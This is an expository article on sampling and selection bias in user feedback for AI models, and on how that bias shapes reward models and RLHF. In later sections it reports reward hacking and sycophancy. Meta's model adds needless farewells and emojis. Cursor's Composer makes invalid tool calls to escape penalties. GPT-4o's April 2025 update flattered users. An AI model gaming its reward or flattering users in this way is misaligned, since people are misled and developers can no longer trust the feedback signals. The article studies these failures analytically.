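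The probability of asking can fall to zero where all remaining candidates agree. That is safe for choosing between them, because the answer would favour none of them, but the developer can't then use the same log to measure satisfaction. A fixed minimum probability allows both uses. It also helps if the developer later wants to train a new kind of model on the old answers.

The simple weights assume that the software makes a separate decision about each conversation. A developer might instead choose from a stored batch, for example to decide which users to email, and never pick the same conversation twice. Each pick then changes the chances of the rest. For $M$ picks from a batch of $N$, Farquhar and colleagues give pick number $m$ the weight

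$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the chance of picking that conversation at that step. With two picks from ten conversations, the first gets a weight of 1 if its chance was the even 10%, about 0.33 if it was 40%, and about 1.89 if it was 5%.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, these weights removed the bias from the measured error, as the theory predicted, without making the measurement less precise. But using such weights in training can make neural networks slightly worse, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend them mainly for evaluation, where they have little downside. A developer can use the same log for both purposes, applying the weights when reporting satisfaction and leaving them out when training a large reward model.

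### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented public example is Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site invites every visitor to vote, so its sampling policy determines only which pair of models a visitor sees.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that favours pairs of models for which one more vote would narrow the margin of error most. If two pairs have equally variable results but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the rule picks the first about 31 times as often. The paper's Bradley-Terry scores weight each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair, so they estimate what the site would have found by showing all pairs equally often.

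The same weighting would help with the three letters to the landlord. If the software asks users to compare the polite letter with its faulty copy a tenth as often as it asks about the other pairs, the threatening letter ranks first in the raw data. Counting each answer about that pair ten times puts the polite letter back in first place.

How much the rule helps depends on what the developer wants to learn. In simulations based on 213,576 real votes, Chiang and colleagues needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, down from 6,800 when pairs were chosen at random. To estimate the models' overall scores, they needed 16,400 instead of 17,200, only 5% fewer. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports a much larger benefit for learning which model suits which prompt. On a benchmark with 3,355 human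 comparisons, adaptive sampling reached nearly 80% accuracy, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing.

The site's actual policy was simpler. An earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, the top ten models a weight of 3, and the best model from each of the top ten companies a weight of 1. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the site used the rule from the 2024 paper. On some days the site showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of votes, about ten times the highest rate for models from the non-profit Allen AI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

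LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in July 2025 the site introduced an improved scheme that weights each vote inversely to how often such match-ups appear. The margins of error grew, so more models tied. The company later published the code as *Arena-Rank*, which lets outsiders check the calculation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, states that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

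That claim is too strong, because some probabilities are zero. Once the site retires a model, nobody can compare it with newer models or on newer kinds of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one task to another. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the researchers retired one of the four halfway through, the final ranking changed completely. If retirements split the models into two groups that are never compared with each other, scores can't rank a model in one group against a model in the other.

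LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that there was no evidence rankings would differ, and that the scores in one cited example had overlapping margins of error. But those margins account only for random error, not for errors from comparisons that never took place. The weights also can't correct for who votes, and Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

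### When users decide whether to answer

The example so far assumes that everyone who is asked for feedback gives it. Suppose instead that 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users respond, in both easy and hard conversations. Weighting each response by one divided by its asking probability then gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 87.7%, while the true rate is 90.5%. The correct weight is one divided by the product of the asking probability and the response rate, but the developer doesn't know the response rate and has to estimate it.

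**Post-stratification** sorts conversations into groups, measures satisfaction in each, and averages the results using the groups' real shares of traffic. In the earlier example, legal questions made up 10% of conversations, and 44% of their users were satisfied, compared with 84% of everyone else. If 40% of legal users respond but only 10% of others do, raw satisfaction is 72%. Weighting the groups by their shares gives the correct 80%. This assumes that within each group, people who respond are as satisfied as those who don't. If dissatisfied legal users are more likely to respond than satisfied ones, both the legal figure and the average will be too low.

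**Propensity models** estimate a separate response rate for each user and conversation. Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first uses logistic regression to predict who responds from known features, such as age or topic. It assumes that these features capture everything that connects responding with opinion. The second lets the response rate depend on the opinion itself:

$$P(R=1 \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid R=1)\,P(R=1)}{P(Y)}$$

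The developer can compute every term on the right from the log except $P(Y)$, the true distribution of opinions, which has to come from a random sample. In the earlier thumbs example, 3.2% of users clicked and half of the clicks were positive. If a random sample shows that 80% of users are satisfied, then satisfied users respond at a rate of 0.5 × 0.032 / 0.8 = 2%, and dissatisfied users at 8%. The random sample already gives overall satisfaction, but the developer can use these rates to weight thousands of clicks for training. This assumes that each group's response rate is the same for every topic.

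Schnabel's team tested the second approach on Yahoo's music ratings. The data included over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves and about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs, which the team used to estimate response rates. Weighting reduced the squared error of predicted ratings for other random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, 290 people rated coats from a simulated shop, and the team estimated response rates using logistic regression without a random sample. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09, but the datasets are too different to show that the random sample caused the larger improvement on Yahoo's data. In both tests, people mostly chose which items to rate, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to answer a request.

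**Doubly robust estimation**, which Schnabel and colleagues mention as a promising next step, combines weights with a model that predicts each user's judgement. It starts from the average prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on users who answered. Suppose a model predicts 97% satisfaction in easy conversations and 60% in hard ones, when the true figures are 95% and 50%. If 90% of conversations are easy, its average prediction is 93.3%. If the weights are right, the correction is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8 points, which gives the true average of 90.5%. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate is still correct. At least one of the two has to be right, but both usually depend on the assumption that known features explain who answers. When dissatisfied users respond more often for reasons the features don't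 capture, both can be wrong.

**Heckman's selection model**, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, allows opinion to affect who answers. It assumes that the unexplained parts of a person's opinion and of their willingness to respond follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The average answer is then

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $\sigma$ the spread of opinions, and $\lambda$ a number that grows as the response rate falls. It is 1.16 at a 30% response rate and 0.97 at 40%.

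To estimate the correlation reliably, the developer needs something that changes the response rate without changing opinions, such as a randomly offered credit. Suppose 30% of users answer a plain request and give an average of 3.77 out of 5, while 40% answer when offered a credit and average 3.81. Under the model, the 0.04 difference comes from a fall of 0.19 in $\lambda$, so $\rho\sigma$ is about −0.2. For the plain request, $\lambda$ is 1.16, so the correction is 0.2 × 1.16, or about 0.23. Adding this to 3.77 gives an estimated true average of about 4.0.

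The correction is six times as large as the difference it is calculated from, so any error in the difference is also multiplied by six. If each group has 10,000 users and opinions have a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.05, and the correction has a margin of nearly 0.3. The correction also assumes that the bell curve holds for people who would not answer under either offer. Extrapolating from paid respondents produced large errors in the Norwegian survey.

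### A test on simulated feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan compared several corrections on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI replies with scores from GPT-4. They took 20,000 replies to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made true quality 62.5%. They used software to sort the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half the prompts because the software couldn't place them.

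They then simulated users. Each topic had its own response rate for satisfied users, between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. The resulting estimates were:

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Same for everyone | 26% | – |
| Inverse probability weighting | Depend only on topic | 38% | – |
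| Basic Bayesian model | Depend only on topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Shared rates | Depend only on satisfaction | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate rates, little outside knowledge | Depend on both | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate rates, informed | Depend on both, within a likely range | 55% | 38–72% |

Weighting helped only a little because it used each topic's overall response rate. This corrected for some topics getting more responses than others, but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to respond within each topic.

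Only the informed model's interval contained the true value. Its outside knowledge was two rough assumptions, that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Over 50 repetitions with new simulated response rates, the informed model's interval contained the true value every time but was typically 40 points wide. The basic model's interval was about 6 points wide and never contained the true value.

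Morandi and Viswanathan explain that outside knowledge is necessary because, within a topic, the log contains only two counts, positive and negative responses, while true satisfaction and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users are all unknown. In the thumbs example, the 160 positive and 160 negative clicks from 10,000 conversations fit 80% satisfaction if satisfied users respond at 2% and dissatisfied users at 8%. They also fit 50% satisfaction if everyone responds at 3.2%, and 20% if the rates are 8% and 2%. Checking how well each model predicts the log doesn't help to choose between them. In the simulation, the basic model fitted the log about as well as the informed one, although its estimate was 26 points too low.

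The test favoured the informed model. Its assumed 7% was exactly the average rate in the simulation, and its ratio of 2.5 was close to the typical simulated ratio of about 3. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the informed estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average and 0.2 for simple weighting. About 17% of simulated interactions received feedback, far more than in most real products. All of the feedback was simulated, and GPT-4 supplied the "true" quality.

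The advice on where to get the outside knowledge is also doubtful. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of users are satisfied, so that the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up shows how much more readily dissatisfied users respond. In the thumbs example this gives a ratio of 1, when the true ratio is 4. The satisfaction estimate then centres on the assumed 50% instead of the true 80%. Wide ranges around the assumptions make the estimate less certain but don't move its centre.

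A developer can estimate the ratio better by requesting feedback at random and following up with people who don't respond. Morandi and Viswanathan expect response rates to stay the same in new versions of a model if the buttons don't change, but a change of tone could also alter them. In the earlier example of a warmer assistant, a developer who still assumes the old ratio of 4 will estimate satisfaction at 86% when it is still 80%.

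## What training does with a biased sample

If a developer trains a reward model on feedback without correcting for response rates, the model's scores will partly reflect those rates. A short formula gives the size of the error. Meta and OpenAI have described products in which something similar seems to have happened.

### Satisfaction plus a response-rate term

Let $p$ be the share of users who are satisfied with a reply, $a_1$ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $a_0$ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Out of $N$ users, $Npa_1$ click thumbs-up and $N(1-p)a_0$ click thumbs-down. A reward model trained to tell the two kinds of click apart learns the log-odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks:

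$$\ln\frac{p\,a_1}{(1-p)\,a_0} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

The first term on the right is the true log-odds of satisfaction, and the second is the log of the ratio between the two response rates.

Suppose an assistant gives one tenant a warm answer and correctly refuses to backdate a letter for another. Each reply satisfies 80% of the users who receive it, so the true log-odds are 1.39 for both. For 10,000 users per reply, the log might look like this:

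| | Click rate (satisfied / dissatisfied) | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | 4% / 2% | 320 | 40 | 2.08 |
| Correct refusal | 0.5% / 5% | 40 | 100 | −0.92 |

The scores are 3 units apart, although users are equally satisfied with both replies. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 means 95% of users would prefer the warm answer. The warm answer could satisfy only 17% of users and still score as high as the refusal.

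If dissatisfied users were four times as likely as satisfied users to click, whatever the reply, every score would fall by 1.39 and the ranking would stay the same. The ratio can also differ between legal questions and recipes without doing much harm, because only differences between replies to the same prompt matter. The bias does damage when the reply itself changes who clicks, as warmth and refusals do here.

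Epidemiologists use the same identity when they study a rare disease by recruiting most of the patients but only a few healthy people. They know both recruitment rates, so they can subtract the second term. In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) note that the identity still holds when the ratio varies from case to case, and show that a constant ratio is harmless only if the model can fit the truth. In their invented example, oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for the tenth of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model that allows oatmeal only one effect estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4. When the same model is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the estimate falls to 0.44. The crude reward model with a single rule about length reversed its preference for the same reason.

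### Counting silence as dislike

When a developer assigns the label 0 to every reply that gets no positive reaction, as Meta did with hearts, the reward model learns the product $p \times a_1$, which is 3.2% for the warm answer and 0.4% for the refusal. The warm answer would now tie with the refusal if it satisfied only 10% of users.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this labelling on three public datasets with known ratings, simulating users who react to only some of the replies they like. Reward models that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. The team's own method, which estimates satisfaction and readiness to react separately, explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The difference was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual in real products.

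But Wang and colleagues' proof that their method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who is satisfied and who reacts are correct. As with the thumbs clicks earlier, the log isn't enough to check this. The reaction rate would be 0.4% if 80% of users were satisfied and 0.5% of those clicked, but also if 10% were satisfied and 4% of those clicked.

Labelling single replies instead of comparing pairs isn't the main problem. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. In that dataset, though, every label came from an actual judgement.

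### Hearts at Meta

For the Meta AI chatbot, Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%. This did little harm in itself, because it multiplied every reply's odds of a heart by about 111, which adds the same 4.7 to every log-odds score.

The team compared three versions of the assistant, which differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts:

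| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Replies became more cheerful but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and it said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish.

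In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give hearts as they leave. A farewell therefore raises $a_1$, the readiness to click, but saying goodbye early does not satisfy users.

But farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase. If an extra 2% of messages say goodbye and each is twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts rise by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. Counting hearts can't show whether people liked that tone better or were just more inclined to react to it.

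The smaller increase is also uncertain. A million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so 9.7% is fewer than 100 extra hearts. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, but it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, and one person may have sent many. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and might include zero. The 28% increase is much more certain, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

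Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies and considered it useful mainly for tone. They suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The assistant could then say goodbye when a user is leaving, but would not be rewarded for saying it every turn.

### Thumbs and the failed twelfth version

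Nie and colleagues had a different goal for Meta's AI characters, which was to increase how much people used them. They trained models to predict several user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user kept chatting. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
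- Users tend to click at the end of a chat, which rewards flattery, as described earlier.
- The ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict feedback by recognising the use without judging the reply.
- A user's mood from earlier in the conversation carries over, so the models give too little weight to the latest reply.

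Clarifying questions and farewells distort the ranking directly because they change the response ratio between replies to the same prompt. Differences between uses should mostly cancel out when replies to the same prompt are compared, unless a reply can change the use, for example by turning a chat about films into a flirtation. The carried-over mood is a different kind of error, because the user's click isn't really a judgement of the reply it is attached to.

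The twelfth version of Meta's characters went wrong. Before each release, Meta checks how often its reward models rate the new version's replies above the old version's. A reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12 higher in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. One trained on internal traffic rated it higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, the average share of days on which people used the characters barely changed (+0.05%), and those who used them at all used them 2.9% less. Emoji use also spiked around this version.

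Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. They use predicted thumbs and predicted continuation only as extra scores when picking good replies for the training set. They cite the failure of version 12 as one reason for this caution, but the main reward in their system came from annotators' preferences. The failure is therefore stronger evidence that training can over-optimize any learned reward than that thumbs data caused the problem.

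Engagement is also measured on a selected sample. The amount of use is averaged over people who used the characters at least once that week, so a version that drives away casual users could raise the average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

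OpenAI believes the update's changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account doesn't include the signals' weights or a comparison with a version trained without thumbs data, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

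Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI teams who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They also report that OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic as well. A signal introduced in April can't explain the March version's sycophancy. Earlier versions may have used thumbs data in some other way, since OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes such feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. The statement blames the April failure on too much focus on "short-term feedback".

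The tests before release missed the problem partly because they measured the same thing that training rewarded. OpenAI's usual trial with a small number of users, which covers usage, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and side-by-side choices, went well. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model.

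According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. A return rate covers everyone in a trial, including those who never click a button, so a biased sample of clickers probably wasn't the whole problem. Many silent users seem to have liked the update too, at least for a while. The complaints after its release also came from people who chose to speak up, so they don't show what most users thought. One of OpenAI's planned remedies is an opt-in test phase for people interested in giving direct feedback, but that group may not be any more representative.

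### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward model can be only slightly biased and still produce a very different assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which the trained assistant writes reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing that reply, $r(y)$ is the reward score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores.

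If the score contains the term $\ln(a_1/a_0)$, the exponential turns it into $(a_1/a_0)^\beta$. Suppose the starting model answers a question warmly half the time and plainly half the time, and both styles satisfy equally many users. The ratio $a_1/a_0$ is just 20% higher for the warm style. The share of warm answers after training is then:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
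| Warm answers | 50% | 55% | 71% | 86% | 97% |

Picking the best of several replies has a similar effect. If one reply in ten is flattering and the reward model always ranks flattery first, the best of 4 replies is flattering 34% of the time, and the best of 16 is flattering 81%.

For any behaviour $g$, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes its frequency by

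$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. Sycophancy therefore increases when agreeing replies carry more of the exponential weight than corrections do. If the starting model almost never agrees with mistaken users, training has little to amplify.

Gentle training can also move behaviour in the opposite direction from strong training. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. Starting from an even split between corrections and agreement, training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces agreement slightly, to 49%. With $\beta = 1$, the few agreeing replies that score 5 dominate and agreement rises to 85%. A developer who checks for sycophancy early in training could miss the later rise.

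The researchers tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. Sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, so optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the scores already favour.

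They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average for corrections, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, subtracting about 1.76 from the score of every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 50%. To apply this penalty, the developer has to know when a user is mistaken and when a reply agrees with them, and agreement is hard to detect when it is only implied. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in a full training run.

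### The next round of data

A trained assistant affects the feedback that developers collect for its successor. For example, its style remains in the conversations that developers use as prompts. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so that the model couldn't reward emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the assistant copied the style of earlier turns.

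Rapid retraining makes these loops faster. The software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on how users respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Training then taught the model to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, which works because an invalid call is a fault regardless of the user. Missing feedback can't be handled the same way, since a user who stays silent may be happy with the response.

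Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. At Meta, by contrast, thumbs data discouraged clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, and that each one helps engineers find a flaw in the reward. This is true of tricks that annoy users, but much less true of flattery.

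The assistant's behaviour also affects which users stay to give feedback. Suppose half of 1,000 users prefer a warm assistant and half a plain one. Each update makes the assistant warmer, and before the next one, 10% of the users who prefer warmth and 30% of those who prefer plainness leave. After three rounds, about 365 users who prefer warmth remain and 172 who prefer plainness. Even a survey that every remaining user answered would show 68% favouring warmth. Sampling users at random can't correct this, because it reaches only current users.

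It is uncertain how large this effect is in practice. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, found that most users of a given model soon leave. A small group of early users stays, often because they have built their work around the model. Some who left DeepSeek's models later returned. *RAW* (2026) notes that nobody has measured at scale how many people stop chatting after a refusal. It proposes estimating this from existing logs by comparing refusals with compliant replies to similar prompts. If refusals drive people away, the next round of feedback will contain fewer judgements from people who were refused.

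When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them objected, partly because they found the newer model cold. A developer who judged GPT-4o by these users' ratings would have heard mostly from people who had chosen to stay with it.

Data that the model can't influence limits the drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a fairly small amount of real data stabilises repeated training even when most of the data comes from earlier models. In a simple version, each new model reproduces its training data exactly, and a tenth of that data comes from a fixed outside source. The gap between the model and that source then shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds. Current users' ratings aren't fully independent, because the assistant affects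 who stays. Answers from people who have left, or who never used the product, are more independent.

### Biased samples and biased judgements

Shapira and colleagues study people's tendency to prefer agreeable answers when judging replies. This bias would exist even if every user answered every request for feedback. It adds to the reward score, as uneven response rates do, and training enlarges both effects.

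Suppose a tenant has missed the deadline for claiming a deposit. An honest reply says that the claim is too late, and a flattering one says that it is still strong. With the outcome known, the honest reply would satisfy 80% of tenants and the flattering one 20%. Immediately after reading, the figures are 50% and 80%. For the honest reply, satisfied tenants click 1% of the time and dissatisfied ones 4%. For the flattering reply, the rates are 4% and 2%. The reward model's scores then depend on whose judgement it learns from, and when:

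| Source of the judgements | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants, once they know the outcome | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| All tenants, immediately | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Only tenants who click, immediately | −1.39 | 2.08 | −3.47 |

Asking at random and getting an answer from everyone would reduce the flattering reply's lead from 3.47 to 1.39, but the flattering reply would still rank higher. To reverse the ranking, the developer needs judgements from people who know more, such as a housing lawyer or tenants who have learned the outcome.

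At ordinary response rates, asking users at random reduces the sampling error but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example of the warm answer and the correct refusal, suppose random requests bring response rates for the warm answer to 35% among satisfied users and 30% among dissatisfied users, and for the refusal to 25% and 40%. The false gap between the two replies then falls from 3 to 0.62, but strong optimisation can still amplify what remains.

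Getting feedback from every user isn't enough on its own, as the lies about bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed. The high thumbs-up rates for potentially disempowering Claude conversations could reflect either bias.

Product feedback may be especially prone to biased judgements because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, and someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply consistent with it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models trained on such ratings are more sycophantic than those trained on other people's ratings. Independent raters are less likely to share the user's mistake, but they know less about what the user wanted. For example, they can check whether the tenant's deadline has passed, but may not realise that the tenant only wanted help writing a polite letter.

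## Put a policy together and test it

Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations a day and its developer is willing to send about 10,000 feedback requests. Nobody has published a standard way to allocate those requests among conversations. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on generative AI and reported no official standards or evidence-based frameworks for designing feedback tools. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires systematic monitoring of high-risk systems after release.

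### Dividing 10,000 requests

The software uses half its request budget to ask for feedback in a random 0.5% of all conversations. That makes 5,000 requests a day, which yield 1,000 answers if 20% of users respond. The other half goes to the 5% of conversations that the software flags because the reward model is uncertain or automated judges disagree. It asks in a random 10% of those 50,000 conversations. Either draw can pick a flagged conversation, so the probability of asking in one is 1 − 0.995 × 0.9, or about 10.5%. Both draws pick the same conversation about 25 times a day.

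If 82% of users are satisfied in ordinary conversations and 42% in flagged ones, true satisfaction is 80%, and a day's log looks like this:

| | Conversations | Asking probability | Requests | Answers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 | 950 | 779 |
| Flagged | 50,000 | 10.45% | 5,225 | 1,045 | 439 |

The raw average is 61%, and weighting the answers to account for the asking probabilities brings it back to 80%. The random slice gives 80% without weighting, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. But only about 50 of its answers come from flagged conversations, so the margin for those conversations is 14 points, which the answers collected by the trigger reduce to 3.

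A 20% response rate may be optimistic. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 0.6% of users answered a survey in LinkedIn's mobile app. At that rate the random slice would produce 30 answers a day, and the developer would need a month to collect 900.

The developer can use all the random answers to measure satisfaction, but testing reward models requires answers that no model has trained on. The simplest way to get them is to permanently assign a random half of users to a test group. The reward model trains on both random and triggered answers from the other half, because triggered answers alone would leave out 95% of the traffic, including any flattering replies that the model is wrongly confident about. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta keeps the conversations it uses for training and evaluation separate. Separating users as well prevents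 a model from scoring well because it has already learned a test user's tastes.

Developers need to check some answers before training on them. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 reactions extracted from users' messages in WildChat. They relabelled just 572 cases in which users had complained about a justified refusal. This raised the model's accuracy at preferring correct refusals from 29% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful reply, from 97% to 72%. A developer who corrects such labels should test for both kinds of mistake.

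Both draws should use the same request, with the same wording and timing, or differences in it might cause differences in the answers. The request also shouldn't show what other people thought. In Karaman's hotel study, guests who wrote a review unprompted saw the hotel's average rating first. Of those who had privately rated the hotel 2 out of 10, which is equivalent to one star, 40% publicly gave it more than one star. Only 4% did among guests who had given the same private rating but came straight from the survey and saw no average.

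### Limits on requests per user

LinkedIn compared members who could see its in-app survey with members who couldn't. The survey reduced business metrics in the short term, but the effect later disappeared when the pauses between surveys were long enough. Limiting requests per user can also improve training data. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users consistently did better.

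But a limit lowers the asking probability for heavy users. If the random slice can reach each user at most once a month, someone with $n$ conversations has an average asking probability of

$$\frac{1 - (1 - 0.005)^n}{n}$$

Suppose half of all conversations come from people who have four a month, and half from people who have 400:

| Conversations per month | Share of traffic | Satisfied | Average asking probability |
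|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 0.496% |
| 400 | 50% | 90% | 0.216% |

True satisfaction is again 80%, but the log shows 76% because heavy users supply less than a third of the answers. Weighting can't correct this bias if the software records a 0.5% chance of asking for every conversation. The software should record each conversation's own probability, which falls from 0.5% for a user's first conversation of the month to about 0.07% for the 400th.

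The trigger can also distort the random slice if both share one monthly limit. Suppose two users have 100 conversations each, and the first has none flagged while the second has 20. The second user's one request for the month will probably go to a flagged conversation. The first user's conversations then have an average 0.39% chance of being reached by the random slice, compared with about 0.18% for the second user's, so the slice under-represents the people who have the most trouble. Giving the trigger and the random slice separate monthly limits avoids this, but users will occasionally get a second request.

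LinkedIn had this general problem with its email surveys. It waits at least 30 days between any two surveys to the same member and 90 days before repeating the same survey, so simple random samples drifted towards light users. Duan and colleagues considered this nearly impossible to correct afterwards, because nobody can perfectly predict when members will visit. A chat service that logs every draw doesn't need to predict visits, because it can calculate the sampling probabilities from the conversations that took place.

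LinkedIn divided members at random into well over 90 groups and surveyed one group a day, so that each group's pause was over before its turn came round again. A chat service could use 30 groups and ask for feedback in about 15% of conversations with that day's group. The developer would still have to adjust for how many conversations each user has that day. A user with one conversation has a 15% chance of a request. A user with ten has an 80% chance of one request, which is only 8% per conversation. Heavy users are therefore over-represented among the people asked, but their conversations are under-represented among the conversations sampled.

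Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys (*HaTS*, Müller and Sedley, 2014) invite a different group of users each week and wait at least 12 weeks before inviting the same person again, so they invite at most about 8% of users in any week. Müller and Sedley still expect heavy users to be overrepresented among respondents, because frequent visitors see the invitation more often.

For surveys that follow an event, such as a search, LinkedIn considers only the first time a member triggers the event each month. This gives everyone who triggers it the same chance of being surveyed, but most requests go out in the first days of the month, so a bad outage then could distort the month's results.

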